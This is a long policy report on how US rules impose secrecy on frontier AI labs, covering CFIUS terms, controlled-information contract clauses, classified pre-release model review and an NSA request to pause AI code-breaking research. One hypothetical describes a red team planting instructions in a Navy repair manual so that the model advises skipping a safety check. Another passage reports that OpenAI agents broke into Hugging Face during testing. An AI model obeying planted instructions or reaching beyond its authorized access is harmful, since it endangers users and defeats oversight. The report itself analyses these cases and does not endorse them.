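Security agreements negotiated with CFIUS are usually not public, although presidential decisions are. The law requires CFIUS to keep information from the parties confidential, with some exceptions. Its annual report describes typical terms without linking them to companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether a lab has a government-approved director or has broken its commitments.

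This confidentiality binds officials more than companies. Cerebras was free to disclose its review, and a listed company may have to tell shareholders about an agreement that materially affects its business. The stock market listings of SpaceX and Anthropic in 2026 could therefore make some terms public.

Some standard terms could also affect people other than investors. CFIUS has required companies to set up a process for approving contracts before third parties get access to systems or data. At a lab, this process could delay or exclude outside safety researchers with no connection to the investor. Limits on sharing technical information could cover a planned paper if officials wrote them broadly enough, though no such clause for a frontier lab is publicly known.

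A lab can usually avoid these terms by turning down the investor or offering only passive shares, which is easiest for the richest labs. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November 2026 listing at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). At that valuation, a 12 percent stake would cost $180 billion, so a Gulf fund is more likely to get a board seat at a younger lab that needs the money.

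## Rules for unclassified but controlled information in defense contracts

A defense contract can restrict what a lab publishes even if none of the work is classified and nobody at the lab has a clearance. Most of these restrictions protect sensitive information known as controlled unclassified information (CUI).

### What counts as CUI

Agencies used to have more than 100 labels of their own for sensitive unclassified documents, such as "For Official Use Only", with no common rules for handling them. In November 2010, President Obama replaced these with a single system through Executive Order 13556. The National Archives oversees the system and keeps a public registry of categories, which include export-controlled information, health records and technical information with military uses. Every category must be based on an existing law, regulation or government-wide policy, so an official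 cannot create one for a particular document.

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) defines controlled unclassified information (CUI) to include information that the government creates or possesses, and information that a company creates or possesses for the government. It does not include information that a company keeps in its own systems if it neither came from an agency nor was made for one. A lab's weights therefore do not become CUI just because the Pentagon buys access to the model.

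| | Classified information | CUI | A company's confidential data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An official with classification authority | An agency, or a contractor following its instructions | The company |
| Test | Disclosure could damage national security | The information fits a category in the registry | The company wants to keep it private |
| Who may see it | Cleared people who need to know | People with a lawful government purpose, unless the category sets stricter limits | Anyone the company chooses |
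| Can the company publish it? | No | Only if the agency allows it | Yes |

Whether information is CUI can depend on who holds it. If a lab gives an agency a confidential description of its training method, the agency may have to treat its copy as CUI, but the lab can still publish its own. An agency also cannot refuse a Freedom of Information Act request just because a document is marked CUI. One of the Act's exemptions must apply.

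### Safeguards and 72-hour reports

The Pentagon applies these rules to companies through clauses in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds to the general procurement rules. The Trump administration has been rewriting both sets of rules, and some clauses have new numbers. For example, the general clause on basic computer safeguards changed from 52.204-21 to 52.240-93, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. But 252.204-7012, 252.204-7021 and 252.204-7000, the three defense clauses that matter most to an AI lab, have kept their numbers.

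Clause 7012 protects "covered defense information". The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo with the current rules, defines this as CUI that the Pentagon marks and gives to a contractor, or that the contractor collects, develops, uses or stores to perform the contract. It can include data sets, technical reports, source code and compiled programs, so a model that a lab tunes for a weapons office could qualify.

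A defense contractor must meet 110 security requirements on any system that holds unclassified but controlled information. It must also report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it, hand over any malicious software it has isolated, and give investigators access to its equipment if they ask. The government must protect trade secrets in the report, and officials may not treat an incident by itself as proof of poor security.

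The clause also applies to subcontractors that will handle covered defense information or provide support the Pentagon considers operationally critical. They report incidents directly to the Pentagon and give the company above them only the report's number. A prime contractor may therefore know that its AI supplier had a break-in without learning what the intruders took.

### Certification and the 2026 suspension

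For years the Pentagon mostly trusted contractors to follow these rules. After its inspector general found in 2019 that many did so inconsistently, it created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which clause 7021 writes into contracts. CMMC checks how well a company protects information and does not decide what is secret. GAO describes three levels:

- **Level 1** covers ordinary contract information that is not meant for the public. The company checks itself each year against 15 requirements.
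- **Level 2** covers CUI. The company, or an accredited outside assessor for defense-related CUI, checks the 110 requirements every three years.
- **Level 3** covers the most critical CUI. Government assessors check 24 further requirements.

The Pentagon began a three-year rollout on November 10, 2025, starting with self-assessments. Phase 2, which would have brought in the outside assessors, was due a year later. On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase 2 and set up a task force to review the whole program. Contracting officers must now remove the suspended requirements from new and existing contracts, but they may still ask for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. In October the task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

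The suspension did not remove the duty to protect CUI or report incidents. A contractor that falsely claims to meet the requirements can still be sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

### Permission to publish

Clause 7000 imposes the most direct secrecy, and it extends well beyond CUI. A contractor may not release "any unclassified information" about any part of the contract, or about a related program, to anyone outside its organization. The text in CustomsMobile's *Disclosure of information* allows exceptions if:

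- the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, has approved the release in writing
- the information was already public
- the information comes from fundamental research.

The research exception applies only if the project involves no covered defense information and the contracting officer has determined in writing that it is fundamental research under Reagan's 1985 directive. A lab that gets an interesting result cannot make that determination itself.

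A company that wants approval must apply at least 10 business days before the planned release and explain what it wants to release, how and why. The clause sets no deadline for an answer and no standard for refusing. Contractors must also put a similar restriction in every subcontract. But contracting officers use the clause only when a contractor will see or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive to publish, so many defense contracts do not contain it.

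Contractors rarely ask for permission to publish. The Pentagon expects about 415 requests a year from 280 companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Extends Administrative Data Collection Again* (2026). Few contractors may want to publish anything, or many may decide not to ask. The figures do not include how many requests officials refuse.

### Security standards for AI developers

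Congress ordered further rules for AI in section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The Pentagon must develop a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" (quoted in Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*) for the AI it acquires, then add the framework to the DFARS and CMMC. The framework will apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Section 1512 separately covers the department's own policy for the AI systems it uses.

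These standards could affect a lab's commercial work more than the CUI rules do. Suppose the Pentagon buys a tuned version of a lab's public model. Someone who steals the original weights would have most of what the military uses, so officials would have good reason to demand protection for the lab's main systems as well as the military copy. The lab would reply that strict controls there would slow all its research. Congress left room for this objection by requiring the Pentagon to weigh the costs of its requirements against the benefits (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025).

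Stronger security could reduce the number of employees and outside researchers who can work with a lab's model weights, but it would not stop the lab from publishing its own research.

Section 1513 binds the Pentagon directly but will bind labs only once their contracts include its standards. That had not happened by July 2026, when the revised DFARS sections on covered defense information and CMMC still contained no requirements specific to AI. The suspension of CMMC's second phase may cause further delay, since Congress chose to implement the new standards through that program.

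### A red-team report for the Navy

Suppose the Navy hires a lab to test whether the lab's model can safely help sailors repair ships. The lab's red team, staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses, hides instructions in a repair manual. The instructions cause the model to generate advice telling a sailor to skip a safety check. The lab writes a report, and its researchers suspect that the public version has the same flaw.

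| Part of the report | Is it CUI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts from the Navy's restricted manuals | Yes | The Navy marked them and supplied them for the contract |
| How the attack changed the repair advice | Probably | These are technical results with a military use, produced for the Navy |
| The attack method, which the lab had developed earlier with its own money | Probably not | It neither came from the Navy nor was made for it |
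| Background from published papers | No | It is already lawfully public |

The Navy's program office should identify the protected information in the contract and say who may receive technical documents. The lab then marks its report to match and asks the contracting officer about anything unclear. The lab can challenge a marking, but the Navy makes the final decision.

Whether the lab may publish its method depends mainly on clause 7000. If the contract contains the clause, a paper describing the Navy tests needs approval even if it omits all CUI. The research exception does not apply, because the project involved covered defense information. A paper presenting only the earlier method, with new tests on the public model, arguably does not concern the contract. The Navy would have a stronger claim to any improvements the lab made during the project. The lab could avoid most of this dispute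 by publishing the method before signing, or by having the contract list the method as the lab's own work.

None of these clauses requires the lab to tell the public about the flaw. The 72-hour rule covers attacks that compromise or threaten a covered system or its data, and a flaw that testers find is probably not an incident until somebody exploits it. Even then, the lab reports only to the Pentagon. In 2026 the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee's draft for the next defense act, proposed a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

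The lab can fix its public model without asking permission, because clause 7000 restricts only releases outside the organization. But its engineers might not be allowed to read the CUI in the report for this work, since improving a commercial product is not obviously a government purpose. It would be better to repeat the attack on the public model with a harmless document, such as a bicycle manual, so that the lab has its own evidence of the flaw that contains no Navy information.

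Warning customers is riskier. The lab has a good argument that a warning based only on the bicycle test is about its own product, but the clause is broad enough that a cautious lawyer might ask the Navy first. Attackers could discover the flaw while the lab waits for an answer.

### Over-marking and the cost of compliance

The evidence on marking comes mostly from contractors' complaints. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked how to reform CMMC, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). The office of its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, reported that contractors and defense leaders called CUI marking a primary operational challenge, and that "inconsistent" marking caused friction. They recommended that program offices mark individual passages, so one sensitive paragraph would not restrict a whole document.

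These complaints are better evidence of confusion than of over-marking, and contractors have an interest in lighter rules. But confusion probably leads to over-marking, because a contractor could lose a contract for failing to protect CUI, while protecting too much carries little penalty beyond the expense. A lab with an unclear contract might therefore treat a whole project as CUI, including results that outside safety researchers could have used.

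Cost estimates vary because they measure different things. GAO cites Pentagon estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 for an assessment, depending on its type, excluding the cost of securing a company's systems. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion. Stone's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that industry executives had warned that the program was pushing small suppliers out of military work.

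A frontier lab can easily afford an assessment, but separating its military work from everything else could be harder. A healthcare company described a similar problem in comments published in *Organized CMMC RFI Responses* (Waldron, 2026). Its systems mixed possible CUI with ordinary patient records, and it said that building a separate network would require duplicate equipment and could endanger patients. A lab whose engineers all use the same code and computing clusters might also have to either build a second system or apply the Pentagon's rules to its existing one.

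### Is this the widest route?

These clauses arguably spread secrecy more widely than any other route, because they require no clearance and pass from contractor to subcontractor. The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, while roughly 12,500 facilities are cleared. Not all of these companies handle controlled unclassified information, but those that do could still outnumber the cleared facilities.

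The rules do not apply to every subcontract. Clause 7012 covers only suppliers that handle covered defense information or provide critical support. A lab that supplies a model to a contractor such as Palantir and never sees what military users type may hold no such information. Clause 7000 does extend to every subcontract, but only under contracts that include it.

Labs can also fall outside the clauses because of what they sell or the type of agreement they sign. Clauses 7012 and 7021 do not apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf products, which companies sell to the government unchanged. This exemption may not cover a model a lab hosts itself, because the procurement rules define an off-the-shelf item as a supply and a hosted model looks more like a service. "Other transaction" agreements, such as OpenAI's 2025 award, fall outside the DFARS, so officials have to negotiate similar terms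 into each one. A lab whose models are in demand might persuade officials to leave out the limit on publishing.

The clauses on controlled unclassified information (CUI) are probably the broadest route to secrecy that depends on a company's consent, but they mostly restrict access to information about the government's own projects. A lab can accept them and still publish its independent research if it keeps the two kinds of work clearly apart. Export rules are broader because they apply even to a lab that has never worked for the government.

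## Secret government review of models before release

A lab can avoid the contract clauses by turning down defense work, but the government also examines models that labs build for the public. These examinations began in 2024 as voluntary safety testing. By August 2026 they had become a review with a classified test and unpublished rules, and the government had a say in who got a new model first.

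### Testing agreements, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after release, study their risks with the companies and suggest safety improvements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or cover other frontier developers.

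That November the institute formed a testing task force with the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the task force had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

Anthropic had already begun secret model testing in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests used a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, and that the company did not disclose the findings. Some secrecy was hard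 to avoid because a model's correct answer about bomb design might itself be Restricted Data.

After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors or medicine. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level Anthropic's team could see, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier. The NNSA could not reveal all its secrets and Anthropic could not hand over users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. According to Anthropic, it caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones. In real use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news.

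This is the best public evidence that secret testing can improve an ordinary commercial product, but outsiders still do not know how much bomb-making information Claude could have provided.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Developers often supply versions of their models with weakened or no safeguards. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

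### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to produce a test and a framework for using it.

Clause (a) requires officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a lab has no right to see how its model scored. If the score is classified, the lab's cleared staff might learn that the model crossed the threshold but not be allowed to tell colleagues which skills were responsible. The test covers only cyber capabilities,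 so a model that was dangerous solely because it could help design a pathogen would not qualify.

Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

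The 30 days therefore end when the first partners get the model, not when the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These read most naturally as protections for the developer, for example by forbidding officials to show the model to a rival. But the wording could also allow terms that stop the developer from discussing the review.

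Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, and the White House order separately preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Commerce therefore did not violate clause (c) when it restricted Anthropic's two models ten days later. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

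### What leaked of the August framework

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 White House staff went through the finished version with companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting, which also included Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement.

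People briefed at the meetings described some of the terms to reporters. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, they gave these details:

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it clearly defines neither phrase.
- It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released.
- During the 30-day review, employees have limited access to the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
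- Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review.
- Companies should preferably submit models that are nearly ready for release.

Nolan takes the limit on employees to apply to the developer's own staff. If so, a lab could not freely use its newest model for up to a month, perhaps including for safety research, which is a striking term for a voluntary program. The limit is less severe because the program prefers nearly finished models, which staff could use freely before the lab submitted them.

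The exclusion of open models is harder to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so an open model with strong hacking skills would seem to need an early check more than a closed one. The fact that export rules generally do not cover published technology does not explain the exclusion either, because the weights would still be private during a pre-release review. Nolan reports disagreement about who benefits from the exclusion. Developers of open models avoid the delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

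### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

The government was already influencing releases before the framework existed. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before because he wanted to make sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

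OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the next day for around 20 companies. It had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company judged that the model was below the "critical" level of danger in its own safety rules. On July 8 the administration cleared a broad launch.

The accounts differ on who chose the first customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, while Axios reported that officials approved them. Records that the government later listed in a lawsuit support Axios. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that these records include messages to AI labs, starting on June 25, that name the partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it had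 derived the names from confidential customer lists. Apparently, the labs proposed customers and officials decided which of them could have the model.

OpenAI described its limited launch as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026). It was voluntary in the sense that no known order compelled it. OpenAI had also been showing the model to officials for about a month, starting before the export order against Anthropic, so its cooperation on testing looks genuine.

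The restriction on customers looks much less voluntary. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch, and he called the change "bad news". The company added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The request also came less than two weeks after Commerce effectively shut down a competitor's best models, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might harm it more than a short delay would.

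### Reports of models held back

The most serious report, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), appeared on December 6, 2026. It said that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. It also said that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the system to a secret regulatory regime.

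VandeHei did not name the models or their developers, give dates or identify a source for this claim. "Pulled back" could refer to cases that were already public, such as Fable 5, Mythos 5 and perhaps GPT-5.6. A rejection would be new, because no lab has publicly acknowledged one. VandeHei had spent the week in Washington and San Francisco, and other reporting supports the same article's account of the administration asking labs to pause research on code-breaking. This makes the claim credible enough to investigate, but it is weak evidence of how often officials reject models.

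If officials did reject models, the labs have not said so publicly. Staying silent is easier before release than it was for Anthropic in June, when customers lost a product they were already using. If officials stop a model that a lab has never announced, the public may not notice, and the lab may prefer not to tell investors or competitors about the setback.

### Is this a licensing system?

Critics on the left and right call the review de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch that the order had created an involuntary preapproval system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy.

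The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that government review now amounts to licensing. The left-leaning think tank argues that officials set the standards for a model, choose its first users and decide when the public can have it. It worries that a president could play favorites by holding back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or by naming only one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election. It does not allege that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate.

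Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, agrees that the order rejects licensing, but says a workable mandatory system could later be built on the government benchmark.

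The critics are mostly right about how the system worked in June and July, when two leading labs waited for officials to agree before widely releasing their best models. But a lab that released a model without approval would break no known law, an important difference from a real license. The main pressure comes from the Commerce Department's export powers, and no court has ruled on how far those powers extend to AI models. A lab could challenge an export order it received after refusing a request, but a lab that agrees to wait has little to challenge, so courts may never get the chance to block the system in the way Just Security predicts.

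### The government's reasons for secrecy

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies on September 1 to make them disclose the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the program's legal basis. Protect Democracy's complaint, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), states that new models were already going through the review.

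On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records and would release none of them, even in part. Its reasons, as Bot Mutiny summarizes them, differ by record:

| Record | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|
| The seven-page framework, dated July 31 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations and legal advice |
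| 28 messages to labs about trusted partners | National security, the same 2015 law, and companies' confidential business information |
| A May 24 draft of an executive order on AI security | The confidentiality of internal deliberations and legal advice |

The government cited the draft order as its record on the program's legal authority. The messages about partners continue until September 17, so officials were still clearing early users well after they finished the framework.

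There are strong reasons to withhold customer lists, since competitors could use them to win business and foreign spies could use them to choose targets. Keeping the test secret is also reasonable, because a lab that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which skills the NSA considers most dangerous.

These arguments do not justify hiding the whole framework. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. Yet in August, a White House official defended the decision not to publish the framework by saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". Officials may have classified all or part of it before or after that remark. If all of it is classified, company staff need clearances to read the rules they have agreed to follow. No court is known to have ruled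 on the government's reasons.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a better division. She accepts that pre-release review is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But she points out that export rules have long published their thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while officials kept their methods of assessment secret. Her five questions are a fair test of the framework, and the public has only partial answers:

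| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | The general criteria that leaked, but not the threshold |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before partners get access, but not what happens if officials need longer |
| Who gets early access? | The approximate number of users for two models, but not the criteria |
| How can a developer appeal? | No procedure |
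| What will the public learn? | No commitment to publish results |

De Mooy proposes that a developer could release its model when the review period ends unless officials invoke a specific law and explain why. She also wants yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. Neither measure would reveal the test itself. The trend, however, is toward less disclosure. De Mooy cites a report that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its own model assessments.

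Secrecy also gives an advantage to the companies that have seen the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that it is unclear whether the framework stops labs from sharing models with allied governments. That could affect the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing Anthropic's models before the June export order.

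### Models that stay inside the lab

Another complaint is that the review starts too late. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026, the best models inside leading labs were about two months ahead of those the public could use. The think tank, which generally supports the administration, calls it a loophole that the 30-day access period applies only to models a lab plans to release to others. A lab could use a more capable model for its own research without telling the government. The institute also cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and fell outside the export order, which named only two models.

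An unreleased model can be stolen, be misused by an employee, or cause harm during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Company researchers traced the incident to early May, when the agents were working on tests of an unreleased model, according to Nolan. A review shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

The institute offers three remedies:

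1. Interpret the framework's words about models "under development" to give the government access as soon as a model matches or beats the lab's best.
2. Require leading companies to provide that access.
3. Have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their internal models can do, either voluntarily or under a requirement.

The first could begin without a new law, although it would conflict with the advice to submit nearly finished models. The second would exceed the legal limit Just Security describes, unless the president found an existing statute that allowed it. Regular reports seem the best starting point because officials would learn of a dangerous capability early, without every experimental model having to move onto a government system. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

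But any of these remedies would extend secrecy further into a lab's research, because most such models are unknown to the public. Publishing the rules and yearly totals would therefore become more important.

### Bills that would set public rules

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to put AI oversight on a public legal basis:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, a bipartisan bill, would create a federal framework for frontier AI led by civilians. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Nolan that oversight should be where people can see and question it, not inside the national security agencies.
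- **The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act**, a discussion draft, combines security testing with independent audits and duties to disclose information. De Mooy notes that it identifies covered models by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.
- **The AI Incident Reporting Act** would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after it receives a report of a serious incident.
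- **The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act** would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment.
- **The AI Kill Switch Act** is, according to the Center for American Progress, an early attempt to deal with some of the problems of restricting dangerous models.

Unlike the NSA's classified threshold, a public computing threshold would let a developer know before training whether it was covered. De Mooy objects that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and that further training can add dangerous skills while using too little computing power to cross the threshold. She would use the threshold only to decide which models to examine, alongside tests of what they can do.

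A law could also take away labs' freedom to refuse. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. That would give the government more power than Executive Order 14409 does, but make that power much harder to use in secret. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

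## The request to halt AI research on code-breaking

An agency can also ask a lab for secrecy without invoking any law. According to several news reports, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked leading labs in fall 2026 to pause research on using AI to find weaknesses in encryption. No known statute lets the NSA halt private research, so the labs could legally refuse. The agency had made a similar request to university cryptographers almost 50 years earlier.

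### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Until the 1970s, governments did most advanced work on codes. In July 1977, as university researchers were starting to publish their own work in the field, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that runs journals and conferences. He warned that publishing cryptography papers, or presenting them to foreigners, might violate the arms-export rules. Meyer worked for the NSA but wrote as a private member of the society, and the agency denied any part in the letter.

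The warning still led researchers at MIT to stop mailing out copies of their paper on RSA, a new encryption method, for several months. At a conference that October, Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented his students' papers for them on a university lawyer's advice. But in May 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that using the arms-export rules to require private researchers to get a license before sharing cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

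After publicity forced the government to lift two patent secrecy orders on cryptographic devices, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, tried persuasion. In a January 1979 speech, he argued that unrestrained publication could harm national security and asked academics for a dialogue. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could request changes, which authors were free to ignore. George Davida, who had received one of the 1978 secrecy orders, was a member of the group and dissented.

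The NSA reviewed a modest number of papers and asked for changes in only a few. The system faded because it was voluntary and more and more cryptographers worked abroad, outside the NSA's influence. It was also fragile. In 1989, Xerox agreed not to publish a paper on new encryption methods by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but someone who had received a copy for review passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

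A request in 2026 had a better chance of working because the NSA had to persuade three labs rather than a whole academic field. Only a few companies had the most capable models and the computing power to run them on hard mathematics.

### From open papers to private reports

As late as July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described improved attacks on two algorithms, though the attacks did not threaten systems in use. By then, private talks with the government were under way. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

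The NSA responded by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the research. It wanted the labs to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The New York Times first reported the request on December 3, weeks after the NSA made it, and *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the Times story.

On December 2, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*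 that the NSA did not specify which existing systems the discoveries affected. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the faster upgrade.

The warnings confused people. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), cryptocurrencies plunged, and on December 5 the government and the two labs issued coordinated statements to restore calm. In their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the labs confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The labs had reported these promptly and were consulting officials on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely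 used cryptography.

### Who paused?

The accounts differ on how many labs agreed to the NSA's request:

| Account | Whom the NSA asked | Who paused |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, December 3 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Both, at the NSA's request, as Reuters describes the story |
| Joint statement, December 5 | Does not mention a request | Announces no pause |
| VandeHei in Axios, December 6 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Unclear whether all did |
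| Reuters, December 7 | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | All three |

The Reuters account in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) is the most specific. Two anonymous sources said Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, and OpenAI declined to add to the joint statement.

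The joint statement does not contradict this. The labs wrote that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, but a lab could continue such tests and still stop looking for new attacks. They also cited an argument against slowing legitimate research, which suggests that someone had asked them to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming the request on a December 6 podcast. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. All three labs therefore probably paused at least some work, but how much remains unclear.

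### What the labs and their advisers may say

Officials could request the pause only because the labs had told them about their progress. If reporting a discovery leads to months of lost work, a less cooperative lab might report later or more vaguely.

The secrecy has also spread beyond the labs. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, named no affected algorithms in its December 3 statement. Academic cryptographers, who would normally explain a discovery like this to the public, have mostly stayed silent about the unpublished findings.

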